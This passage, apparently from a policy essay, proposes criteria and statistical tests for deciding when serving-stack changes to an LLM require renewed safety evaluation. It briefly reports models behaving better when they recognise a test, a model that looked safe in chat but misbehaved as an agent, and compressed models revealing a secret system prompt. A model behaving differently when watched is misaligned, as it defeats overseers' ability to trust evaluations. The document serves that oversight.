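People should then review the flips without knowing which system wrote each answer. At least two people should label each case so that the developer can measure how much they agree. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* did not have at least two people label each case.

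Reviewing only the flips can lower the count of changes but never raise it, because any real change the judge missed is among the unflipped answers. Vitale's migration had 396 unflipped answers. If people checked 100 of them at random and found no missed changes, the judge could still have missed a change in up to about 3% of the 396, or 12 answers.

The scoring rule must also stay fixed. Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its text, and the model's mathematics score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

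### Random sampling and repeated prompts

Most services sample at random, so an unchanged system can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. If a prompt gets an unsafe answer 10% of the time on both the original and the changed system, one answer from each will differ in safety 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The developer should run each prompt several times on both systems and compare the shares of unsafe answers.

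*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two systems on the same questions reduces the standard error of the comparison from about 6 percentage points to 4, and averaging repeated answers reduces it further, to 1 or 2.

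Sampling more answers to a prompt or rewording it doesn't create a new independent prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* uses 30 questions with six wordings each and treats each question as the independent unit. If answers to different wordings of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would provide about as much information as 51 independent ones. A developer that needs 14,750 independent prompts therefore can't get them by writing 1,000 prompts in 15 wordings each.

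### Choosing prompts and controls

Most prompts in an ordinary refusal test do little to distinguish the two systems, because both firmly refuse them. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions whose results are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on a large benchmark with slightly random sampling, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of the benchmark but kept 86% of the results that later flipped under 4-bit quantization. A developer could use the same method to find prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

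A test made only of such prompts would exaggerate the flip rate for ordinary users. It could also miss the worst kind of fault, where the changed system complies with requests the baseline always refused. The developer should therefore also test a random sample of ordinary harmful requests and report the two sets of results separately.

Selecting attacks because they failed can also create a false alarm. Suppose the developer saves 200 attacks that failed against the baseline, each with a true success rate of 10%. About 20 will succeed against the new system even if the change had no effect. The developer can detect this by rerunning all 200 against the baseline, where about 20 should also succeed.

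Kadadekar's protocol pairs refusal prompts with ordinary capability questions, to distinguish a loss of refusals from a general disturbance. The capability questions also help catch a badly damaged model, which might answer harmful requests with nonsense that a judge would probably label safe. Kübler and colleagues found damage this severe in one test, where a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 18% and the original scored 57%, apparently because of a bug in the serving program. The developer should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a system that refuses everything would pass a test of refusals alone.

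For dangerous capabilities the test runs in the opposite direction: the developer has to rule out a rise in success larger than the margin.

### Conversations and agents

In a long conversation, one changed answer affects everything that follows, so the whole conversation should count as a single trial. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues use this approach in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* to study services that switch models partway through. They compare each switched conversation with one that has no switch and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole conversations.

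Agent tasks are expensive to run, so test sets are usually small. With 71 hacking tasks, one run of each and a flip rate of 10%, the sample-size formula gives a smallest workable margin of about nine points. Repeating the tasks reduces random sampling noise, but it doesn't make the 71 tasks more representative of other attacks. Small refusal tests are also limited in what they can detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift*, a test with 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

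Official guidance doesn't yet settle these questions, so each developer has to justify its own equivalence margins. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on testing models and agents that was open for comment until March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover refusal testing, agents or the interpretation of results.

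### Many tests and many releases

Developers usually test for several kinds of harm, and pooling the results into one score can hide a loss in a single category. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama 3.1 8B's weights in 8 bits, the pooled score gave no clear evidence of a loss, but a test based on the largest drop on any one benchmark did.

If the new system has to pass in every category, the chance of wrongly accepting it doesn't grow with the number of categories, but the chance of wrongly rejecting it does. With ten independent categories and 80% power in each, an unchanged system would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires 98% power in each, which takes a little more than twice as many prompts per category.

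Searching the categories for signs of harm can raise a false alarm, since one of them may look worse by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

False passes accumulate over many releases. If a developer tests 20 builds that are each worse than the original by exactly the allowed margin, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The risk of a false pass also rises if engineers keep adjusting and retesting a faulty kernel, or check the results every few hundred prompts and stop as soon as the build passes. The developer should fix the number of prompts in advance, record every attempt, and use a stricter error rate for builds that have already failed.

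Engineers can also fit their changes to a test set they know well. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, beginning with image analysis. An AI developer could have a separate team hold the safety prompts and replace some of them for each release, as long as that team runs the new prompts on the baseline too.

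### What an equivalence test can miss

An equivalence test covers only the settings in which the developer runs it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* describes a model trained further on medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. With the same weights, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions when reasoning was on and 42% when it was off. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have missed most of the harmful answers users would get if the service later turned reasoning off to save money.

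The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users. The same work found no sign that this had affected its results, but could not rule it out. Tests that use ordinary chat prompts can also miss misbehaviour. The same work cites an experiment in which further safety training made a model look well behaved in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

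Testing whether a system's output text has changed at all can catch some behaviour that no scorer measures. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares samples of two systems' outputs, such as continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages, to detect quantization, further training or a substituted model. However, a difference may be harmless, and the result depends on the prompts the tester chooses.

Running more prompts of the same kind makes the developer's existing measurements more precise, but it provides no evidence about conditions the test leaves out. The 2026 bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so no number of prompts sent to fresh sessions would have triggered it.

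## Criteria for deciding when a serving-stack change needs a fresh evaluation

A developer could ask the same five questions about every change to its serving stack. This proposed procedure borrows from aviation, medical-device, nuclear and banking rules, but no regulator or company uses it as a whole, and its numerical limits are only starting points. To classify a change, the developer also needs a record of how the system was configured before it.

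1. Can the developer show that the new system does the same computation for every request? If so, it logs the change.
2. Does the change alter a safeguard, or what a safeguard sees? If so, the developer re-tests its safeguards before release, however little the model's answers have drifted.
3. Does the change exceed the token budget, context, tools or number of parallel attempts used in the dangerous-capability tests? If so, the developer repeats those tests at the new limit.
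4. Does the change alter only the arithmetic, within limits the developer has tested in advance? If so, the developer runs the equivalence test. If the system fails, or the combination is untested, the developer carries out a full behavioural re-evaluation, which means every test of refusals, tendencies and capabilities that software can run.
5. Has the system moved too far from the baseline, or has too much time passed since the developer set it? If so, the developer repeats the whole safety evaluation, including the expert panels, and sets a new baseline.

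Unless the computation is identical, the developer answers all the remaining questions and meets every duty that results, because a single release can weaken a filter and also give an agent more room to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar approach for robots, linking each change to the claims and tests it affects instead of recertifying everything. It warns that a claim about a deployed system can stop being true without any obvious failure.

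### When the computation is identical

Matching file hashes are the simplest evidence that a change does not need a fresh evaluation. If a driver patch leaves every compiled kernel and setting unchanged, the hashes in the configuration record will match, and the developer only has to confirm that the patched machines give the same output on some fixed prompts. If the files differ, the developer needs a reason to expect the same results and a comparison of token probabilities at the text lengths and batch sizes found in production. Batch-invariant kernels make this comparison possible.

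An algorithm's description isn't enough to show that a change can skip a fresh evaluation. Engineers often call speculative decoding "lossless" because the main model checks every token that the smaller model proposes. *FACT* (2026) reports that speculative decoding chose the same token as ordinary decoding at all 52,224 positions tested in 32-bit arithmetic, but a different token at 128 of 12,800 positions in BF16, always where the two leading tokens were tied or almost tied. Such differences soon affect whole answers. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) tested a related method on 1,190 prompts and found that only about 45% of the BF16 answers matched the reference exactly.

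A change that fails this comparison isn't necessarily harmful. *SpecPilot* (2026) points out that requiring identical text rejects sound systems, while testing task accuracy misses faulty ones. In its experiments, ordinary speculative decoding first departed from the reference only where two tokens were close in probability, with one at most about 26% more probable than the other. But if the main model checks the proposed tokens at low precision, the token can change even when the probabilities aren't close. Both kinds of change therefore go on to the other questions.

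A serving-stack change can add risk even when the model's text stays identical. A faster network may deliver the same answers sooner, which helps an attacker who is short of time, so speed increases still count towards the capability limits. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) describes earlier research in which speculative decoding leaked information to an attacker. The developer's security team should look for such leaks separately.

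### Changes to what a safeguard sees

Safeguards need their own test because a monitor can stop working properly while the model behaves as before. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, discarded 70% of a small model's attention cache and gave it 200 harmful prompts, each preceded by about 2,000 tokens of filler. A keyword filter counted 98.0% of the answers as refusals with the full cache and 80.5% with the compressed one. A trained classifier counted 99.0% and 99.5%, and the model's accuracy in mathematics didn't change. A person read 56 answers on which the filter and classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. The model was still refusing, but more often in words that the filter didn't recognise.

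The change in the keyword count was mostly a false alarm, but on a different set of harmful prompts, the classifier's count fell from 97.0% to 92.5%. A developer therefore needs more than one scoring method to tell a false alarm from a real loss. The test prompts also need to be as long as the ones users send, because the keyword count changed only when the prompts included filler.

Compression can also weaken a safeguard written into the system prompt. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, gave two models a system prompt that contained a task and an instruction to keep the prompt secret, then compressed only the part of the cache that held the system prompt. The models still performed the task well but increasingly revealed the prompt to users who asked for it. They leaked most at intermediate levels of compression, because at the highest levels they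 had lost the text they would have revealed. A developer should therefore test the exact compression level it plans to use, and not assume that a test at a higher level covers lower ones.

Taken literally, this criterion would require a fresh evaluation for every new kernel in a service like Claude Fable 5.1, because its probe reads the model's activations. But the amount of testing can depend on the change. For a new kernel, the developer can replay stored conversations through the probe without human testers and compare how many it flags before and after the change. If the developer rewrites the filter, moves its threshold or replaces the fallback model, people should also spend some time attacking the new version, since the stored attacks were aimed at the old one.

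### Going beyond the tested capabilities

The configuration record should list the highest values used in the dangerous-capability tests, such as 50 million tokens per task. Under this criterion, a change needs a new capability test only if it exceeds those values and the old scores had not clearly levelled off before the limit. AISI's results justify this strictness, because models could complete much longer attacks when given a larger token budget with no other change.

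For capability tests, the relevant setting is the highest one a user can select, because an attacker will select it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. It found that most users kept the new default, so the answers they received changed, but anyone could still choose high effort. Under this proposal, the company would have tested refusals at medium effort, because some models behave worse when they reason less, but would not have repeated its capability tests.

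Speed is harder to handle. In August 2026, OpenAI extended its "Fast mode" to prompts of more than 272,000 tokens for three GPT-5.6 models, at up to 2.5 times the standard speed (*Changelog*, 2026). For an attacker with a fixed amount of time, that is about 1.3 doublings of the token budget, or roughly seven percentage points by AISI's illustrative figures. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the capability tests once speed increases have together made the service twice as fast as it was during the last tests.

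Expert panels can't meet every time a developer lengthens the context window. For biology and chemistry, the developer can run its automated tests first and convene a panel only if the results don't rule out a rise in scores larger than a margin set in advance.

### Numerical changes within tested limits

Most routine changes reach this question. The developer prepares for them by testing specific combinations of chip, number format, quantization method and serving program in advance. A new compiler version or kernel for one of these combinations then needs only the equivalence test. For ordinary harmful requests, the developer could start by requiring that the test rule out a net loss of 0.5 points and that the flip rate be no more than one point above the rate between two runs of the unchanged baseline. Requests about weapons need a tighter limit on losses.

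A combination counts as tested only for the model the developer tested it on. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that storing the attention cache in 6 bits raised the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 72B only from 3.71 to 3.73, but raised that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B from 6.52 to about 1,803. Perplexity can't replace the safety test, because for most of the models it was still close to normal at bit widths where their alignment had already collapsed.

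If a change fails an equivalence test, the developer can either abandon it or evaluate the new configuration in its own right. That evaluation may show that the new system is safe enough to release, but the developer then has to publish the new results because it can no longer rely on the old ones. If the equivalence test is inconclusive, the developer can plan a larger one before choosing.

Changes that go beyond arithmetic, such as a new system prompt, usually need the full behavioural re-evaluation. For a change to a numerical setting such as temperature, the developer can use the equivalence test if they have tested values above and below the new one.

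### Total distance and time

The other questions apply to one release at a time, so small losses in safety can add up across releases. Every month, the developer should compare the whole product, from the router to the output filter, with the baseline. If the developer can no longer rule out an unacceptable loss in even one category of harm, it should run a full safety evaluation.

A fresh evaluation is also due after six months, even if nothing seems to have changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's plan for tying some evaluations to noticeable gains in capability, because a gain may be too large for existing protections by the time anyone notices it. The EU Code of Practice requires updated reports on the most capable models at the same six-month interval. Attackers also learn new methods in that time, so old results become less reliable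 even for an unchanged system.

Re-evaluation should continue for as long as any host offers the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

### The questions applied to twelve changes

The table gives the usual outcome for each change made on its own. The monthly comparison and the six-month limit apply to all of them.

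| Change | What decides the case | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Driver patch | Whether kernels and outputs are identical | Logs it if they are; otherwise runs the equivalence test and replays stored attacks through any probe |
| New chip generation | An untested combination, probably faster | Carries out a full behavioural re-evaluation, re-tests probes and checks the total gain in speed |
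| 16-bit to 8-bit weights | Whether it has tested this method on this chip | Runs the equivalence test if so, otherwise a full behavioural re-evaluation; re-tests probes either way |
| Compressed attention cache | The model may lose protective instructions | Re-tests safeguards with long prompts, then treats it like a new number format |
| Speculative decoding | Whether outputs match, and the gain in speed | Runs the equivalence test unless outputs are identical; repeats capability tests if total speed has doubled |
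| Larger maximum batch size | Whether the kernels are batch-invariant at that size | Logs it if they are; otherwise runs the equivalence test at the new size and replays attacks through any probe |
| New compiler version | Whether the compiled kernels differ | Runs the equivalence test on each kind of chip and replays attacks through any probe |
| Different sampling default | Whether the value lies within a tested range | Runs the equivalence test with several answers per prompt, or a full behavioural re-evaluation outside the range |
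| New system prompt | It may alter a safeguard and much else | Re-tests safeguards and carries out a full behavioural re-evaluation |
| Looser filter threshold | It alters a safeguard directly | Re-tests the filter with new attacks; results measured without filters still apply |
| Routing some requests to a smaller model | Users now meet a different model | Re-tests safeguards and evaluates the smaller model fully unless it has its own current results |
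| Doubled context | It exceeds the tested length | Repeats capability tests at the new length, and refusal and safeguard tests with long conversations |

A change in a row with a light duty moves to a heavier duty if it fails its test. When several changes ship together, the developer must meet the duties in all their rows and test the release as a whole.

### Rollbacks, urgent fixes and late discoveries

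A developer that rolls back to an earlier configuration can log the change without a fresh evaluation if every entry in the record matches a configuration that passed, and if nobody has since discovered a weakness in that configuration. It should still run a short check that requests reach the restored version. Restoring only one layer isn't enough, because the result may be a combination that nobody has tested, such as an old system prompt on new kernels.

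Some reversals only partly restore the earlier state. When Anthropic stopped using medium effort as Claude Code's default, it restored high effort for its older models. Opus 4.7, released later that month, defaults to a higher level called "xhigh". The log entry would cover the older models, but the company would need results at xhigh for Opus 4.7.

A developer should install urgent security fixes before running the tests. If attackers can use a flaw to steal weights or switch off a filter, leaving it open for two weeks is probably more dangerous than a slight change in refusals. The developer installs the smallest fix that works, replays stored attacks within a day, and completes the remaining tests within two weeks. Meanwhile, it can lower token limits or watch traffic more closely. The same exception can apply when the developer tightens a filter after discovering a new jailbreak, but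 the developer should soon check how many harmless requests the filter now blocks. The exception can't override existing duties, such as those in the EU Code.

If a developer discovers a fault after release, it should treat the fault as an unapproved change that began on the day it first affected users, and its published results as not applying to affected requests from that day on. In 2025, Anthropic's status page announced the company's technical account of a routing error on 17 September, 43 days after the error began. The developer should rebuild the faulty configuration from its record and test how well it refused harmful requests, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that safety was unaffected. It should then add the missed condition to its regular tests.

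The repair also counts as a change, so under this proposal Anthropic would have installed its exact top-k operation quickly, then run the equivalence test against a build from before the fault.

### Who classifies, who checks and what the public learns

Engineers understand their change best, but they also want to ship it, so they should describe the change and suggest a classification, and a separate evaluation team should decide. If the two disagree, the stricter classification applies. European banks likewise use the stricter classification when they are unsure how to classify a change to a model. The evaluation team also holds the secret prompts and can stop a release.

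An outside evaluator should review a random sample of changes every few months, especially those the developer only logged. These changes receive the least testing, so a misclassified one would go unnoticed the longest. The evaluator needs access to the configuration record but not necessarily to the weights.

AI systems could help search for misclassified changes. After the 2026 bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, Anthropic ran its review tool on the faulty code again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one case, and the engineers already knew the bug was there, so such a tool should supplement the evaluation team's work.

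The developer should publish each change's date, the layer it affected, the tests it triggered and their results, the margins, and the date of the baseline. It can keep prompts, filter thresholds and kernel details secret. An entry for an urgent fix can wait until the fix is in place. Current practice falls well short. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, eight keep public release notes, but only two mark safety-relevant changes and only two offer a machine-readable feed. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* calls for such feeds and for version numbers that track behaviour.

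The criteria should also be public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes entries for the events that require revisiting an evaluation and the conditions for reusing it on another system. A developer could fill in these entries when it publishes a system card, before it knows which changes it will want to make.

### One release with four changes

Suppose a developer plans to move its model to a new generation of chips, store the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, turn on speculative decoding and extend an agent's context from 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. Together, these changes will make the service 1.8 times as fast. The last full safety evaluation took place five months ago, and the service's speed has not changed since. All the kernels are batch-invariant.

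Rounding the weights is enough to change the computation. The engineers still compare the new build with and without speculative decoding, and the outputs match on every test prompt. If something fails later, they can first look for causes other than speculative decoding.

The service has a probe that reads activations, so the evaluation team replays 4,000 stored attacks. The old build flags 3,840 of them (96.0%) and the new one 3,740 (93.5%). This 2.5-point loss exceeds the one-point margin. The engineers adjust the probe's threshold on a separate set of conversations, then test it on 4,000 fresh attacks. The old build flags 3,836 and the new one 3,832. The probe misses 40 attacks only on the new build and 36 only on the old one, which rules out a loss of more than about 0.46 points. The team records that the probe also flags slightly more harmless conversations than before. Because the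 threshold has moved, human testers spend two days attacking the product and find no new weakness.

The longer context exceeds the length used in the capability tests, so the developer runs its 71 hacking tasks five times each on the new build. The success rate rises from 30% to 34%. The developer had judged its safeguards adequate for a rate of up to 40%, but with only 71 tasks, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 43%. It therefore keeps the context at 200,000 tokens while it collects more tasks. The speed gain is below the twofold limit, so it requires no further capability tests for now, but another increase of more than about 11% would cross that limit.

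The developer had tested 8-bit weights on the old chips and 16-bit weights on the new ones, but never 8-bit weights on the new chips. That combination requires a full behavioural re-evaluation even if each change passed separately, because Vitale found far more flips when he changed the chip and format together than when he changed the format alone.

In that re-evaluation, 260 of 20,000 answers to harmful prompts become unsafe and 220 become safe. The net loss is 0.2 points, and its upper limit of 0.38 points is within the margin. But the flip rate is 2.4%, above the 1% limit, so the new build isn't equivalent to the baseline. People read all 260 newly unsafe answers and find none about weapons or serious cyberattacks, and the other automated results also meet the standard for the original release. The developer accepts the new build on this evidence and replaces the old published figures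 with the new ones.

Finally, the monthly comparison of the whole product shows no unacceptable loss, but the six-month limit is a month away. The developer starts the full safety evaluation now, on the new chips, so that it won't have to repeat the automated tests four weeks later. While the expert panels work, the developer releases the upgrade gradually, without the longer context.

### Two rival proposals

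Abraham and Bucknall's graded scheme has three triggers, based mainly on behaviour. The capability trigger, which requires a full re-evaluation, covers new dangerous capabilities and shifts in benchmark scores or refusals. The drift trigger, which requires updated documentation, covers effects such as more frequent failures to follow a required output format. The component trigger requires disclosure within a fixed period when the developer modifies a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, token budget or tokenizer.

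Their scheme helps regulators because outsiders can look for many of these shifts without seeing the configuration. It also prevents anyone from excusing a large change in behaviour on the grounds that the code change was small. In the example, however, moving to new chips would trigger no action until someone measured the effect, because the list of components doesn't mention chips, compilers or kernels. A larger token budget would require only disclosure unless a capability test had already detected the gain. Under the five questions, the nature of the change determines which tests to run, and the results determine what happens next.

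The choice of drift measure also matters. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of a shift in embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. When Vitale changed a model's number format, the monitoring tool Evidently detected a 2% shift in embeddings but flagged no failures, while 3% of the results flipped between correct and incorrect. A refusal can turn into compliance with little change in the answer's subject or vocabulary.

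Vitale's own rule is simpler and sets a drift budget, or maximum flip rate, for each kind of work, such as 1% for safety prompts. He considers 8-bit formats acceptable for code. His software can compare stored answers in less than a tenth of a second without a GPU, and it can stop an automated release that exceeds the budget.

Such a check takes little enough compute to run on every build, and the proposed limit on flips is one version. But a developer relying on that limit alone would have approved the longer context in the example and missed the weakened probe. The limit for safety prompts is also strict compared with DriftBench's own results, where the average flip rate was about 8%. If exceeding the limit always blocked a release, a developer using similar models could make few changes. Under the five questions, exceeding it leads to a fuller evaluation, which the new system may pass.

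Vitale's Portability Risk Index, a statistical model that predicts flip rates, is most useful for planning. If it predicts many flips for a new chip, the developer can look for another number format before paying for the full tests. A low prediction shouldn't replace a safety test, because the index predicts only how often flips occur.

### Objections

Much of the testing is cheaper than it sounds, though cost is the most obvious objection and one reason Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their own triggers. An equivalence test of a week's combined changes that runs 20,000 prompts on two systems, at 500 tokens per answer, generates 20 million tokens. That is less than half the limit for a single long attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks. Human review of the flips will probably cost more than generating the answers. The burden is heaviest for developers that change prompts,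 tools and number formats every few days, because these changes need broader tests. Those developers would have to make such changes less often or build better automated tests.

Developers can also focus on the changes most likely to do harm. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* recommends checking quantization first, then batching, then the mix of requests in a batch.

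A developer could also try to game the criteria. Secret and rotating prompts make it harder to tune a system to the tests, though Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that such prompts don't remove the risk. Splitting a large change into small ones gains less, because the developer compares each release with the baseline. More seriously, the developer could quietly change the criteria. *Silent Revision* (2026), which looks for undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, records a company that announced a move to risk reports every three to six months but never stated that it had dropped its old trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute. Developers should therefore keep old versions of their criteria public and list every difference, including deletions.

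The procedure will also delay less urgent security fixes somewhat, which is a drawback. The exception for urgent fixes avoids much of the delay that critics may fear, but it creates a loophole, because almost any update contains some security improvement. An outside evaluator should therefore review every use of the exception. If the developer misses the two-week deadline for the remaining tests, it should have to keep its temporary restrictions in place until it finishes them.

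The thresholds are partly arbitrary. The evidence does not show that a net loss of 0.5 points is acceptable and one of 0.6 is not, or that six months is better than five. Abraham and Bucknall describe their own thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should matter most. But a developer without written thresholds still has to decide when to test, and it can change its standard whenever a release is late. As its logs accumulate, the developer will have better grounds for setting the thresholds. If changes that passed often turn out to be harmful, the limits are too loose, and if full re-evaluations rarely find a problem that the quick tests missed, the developer has a case for relaxing them.
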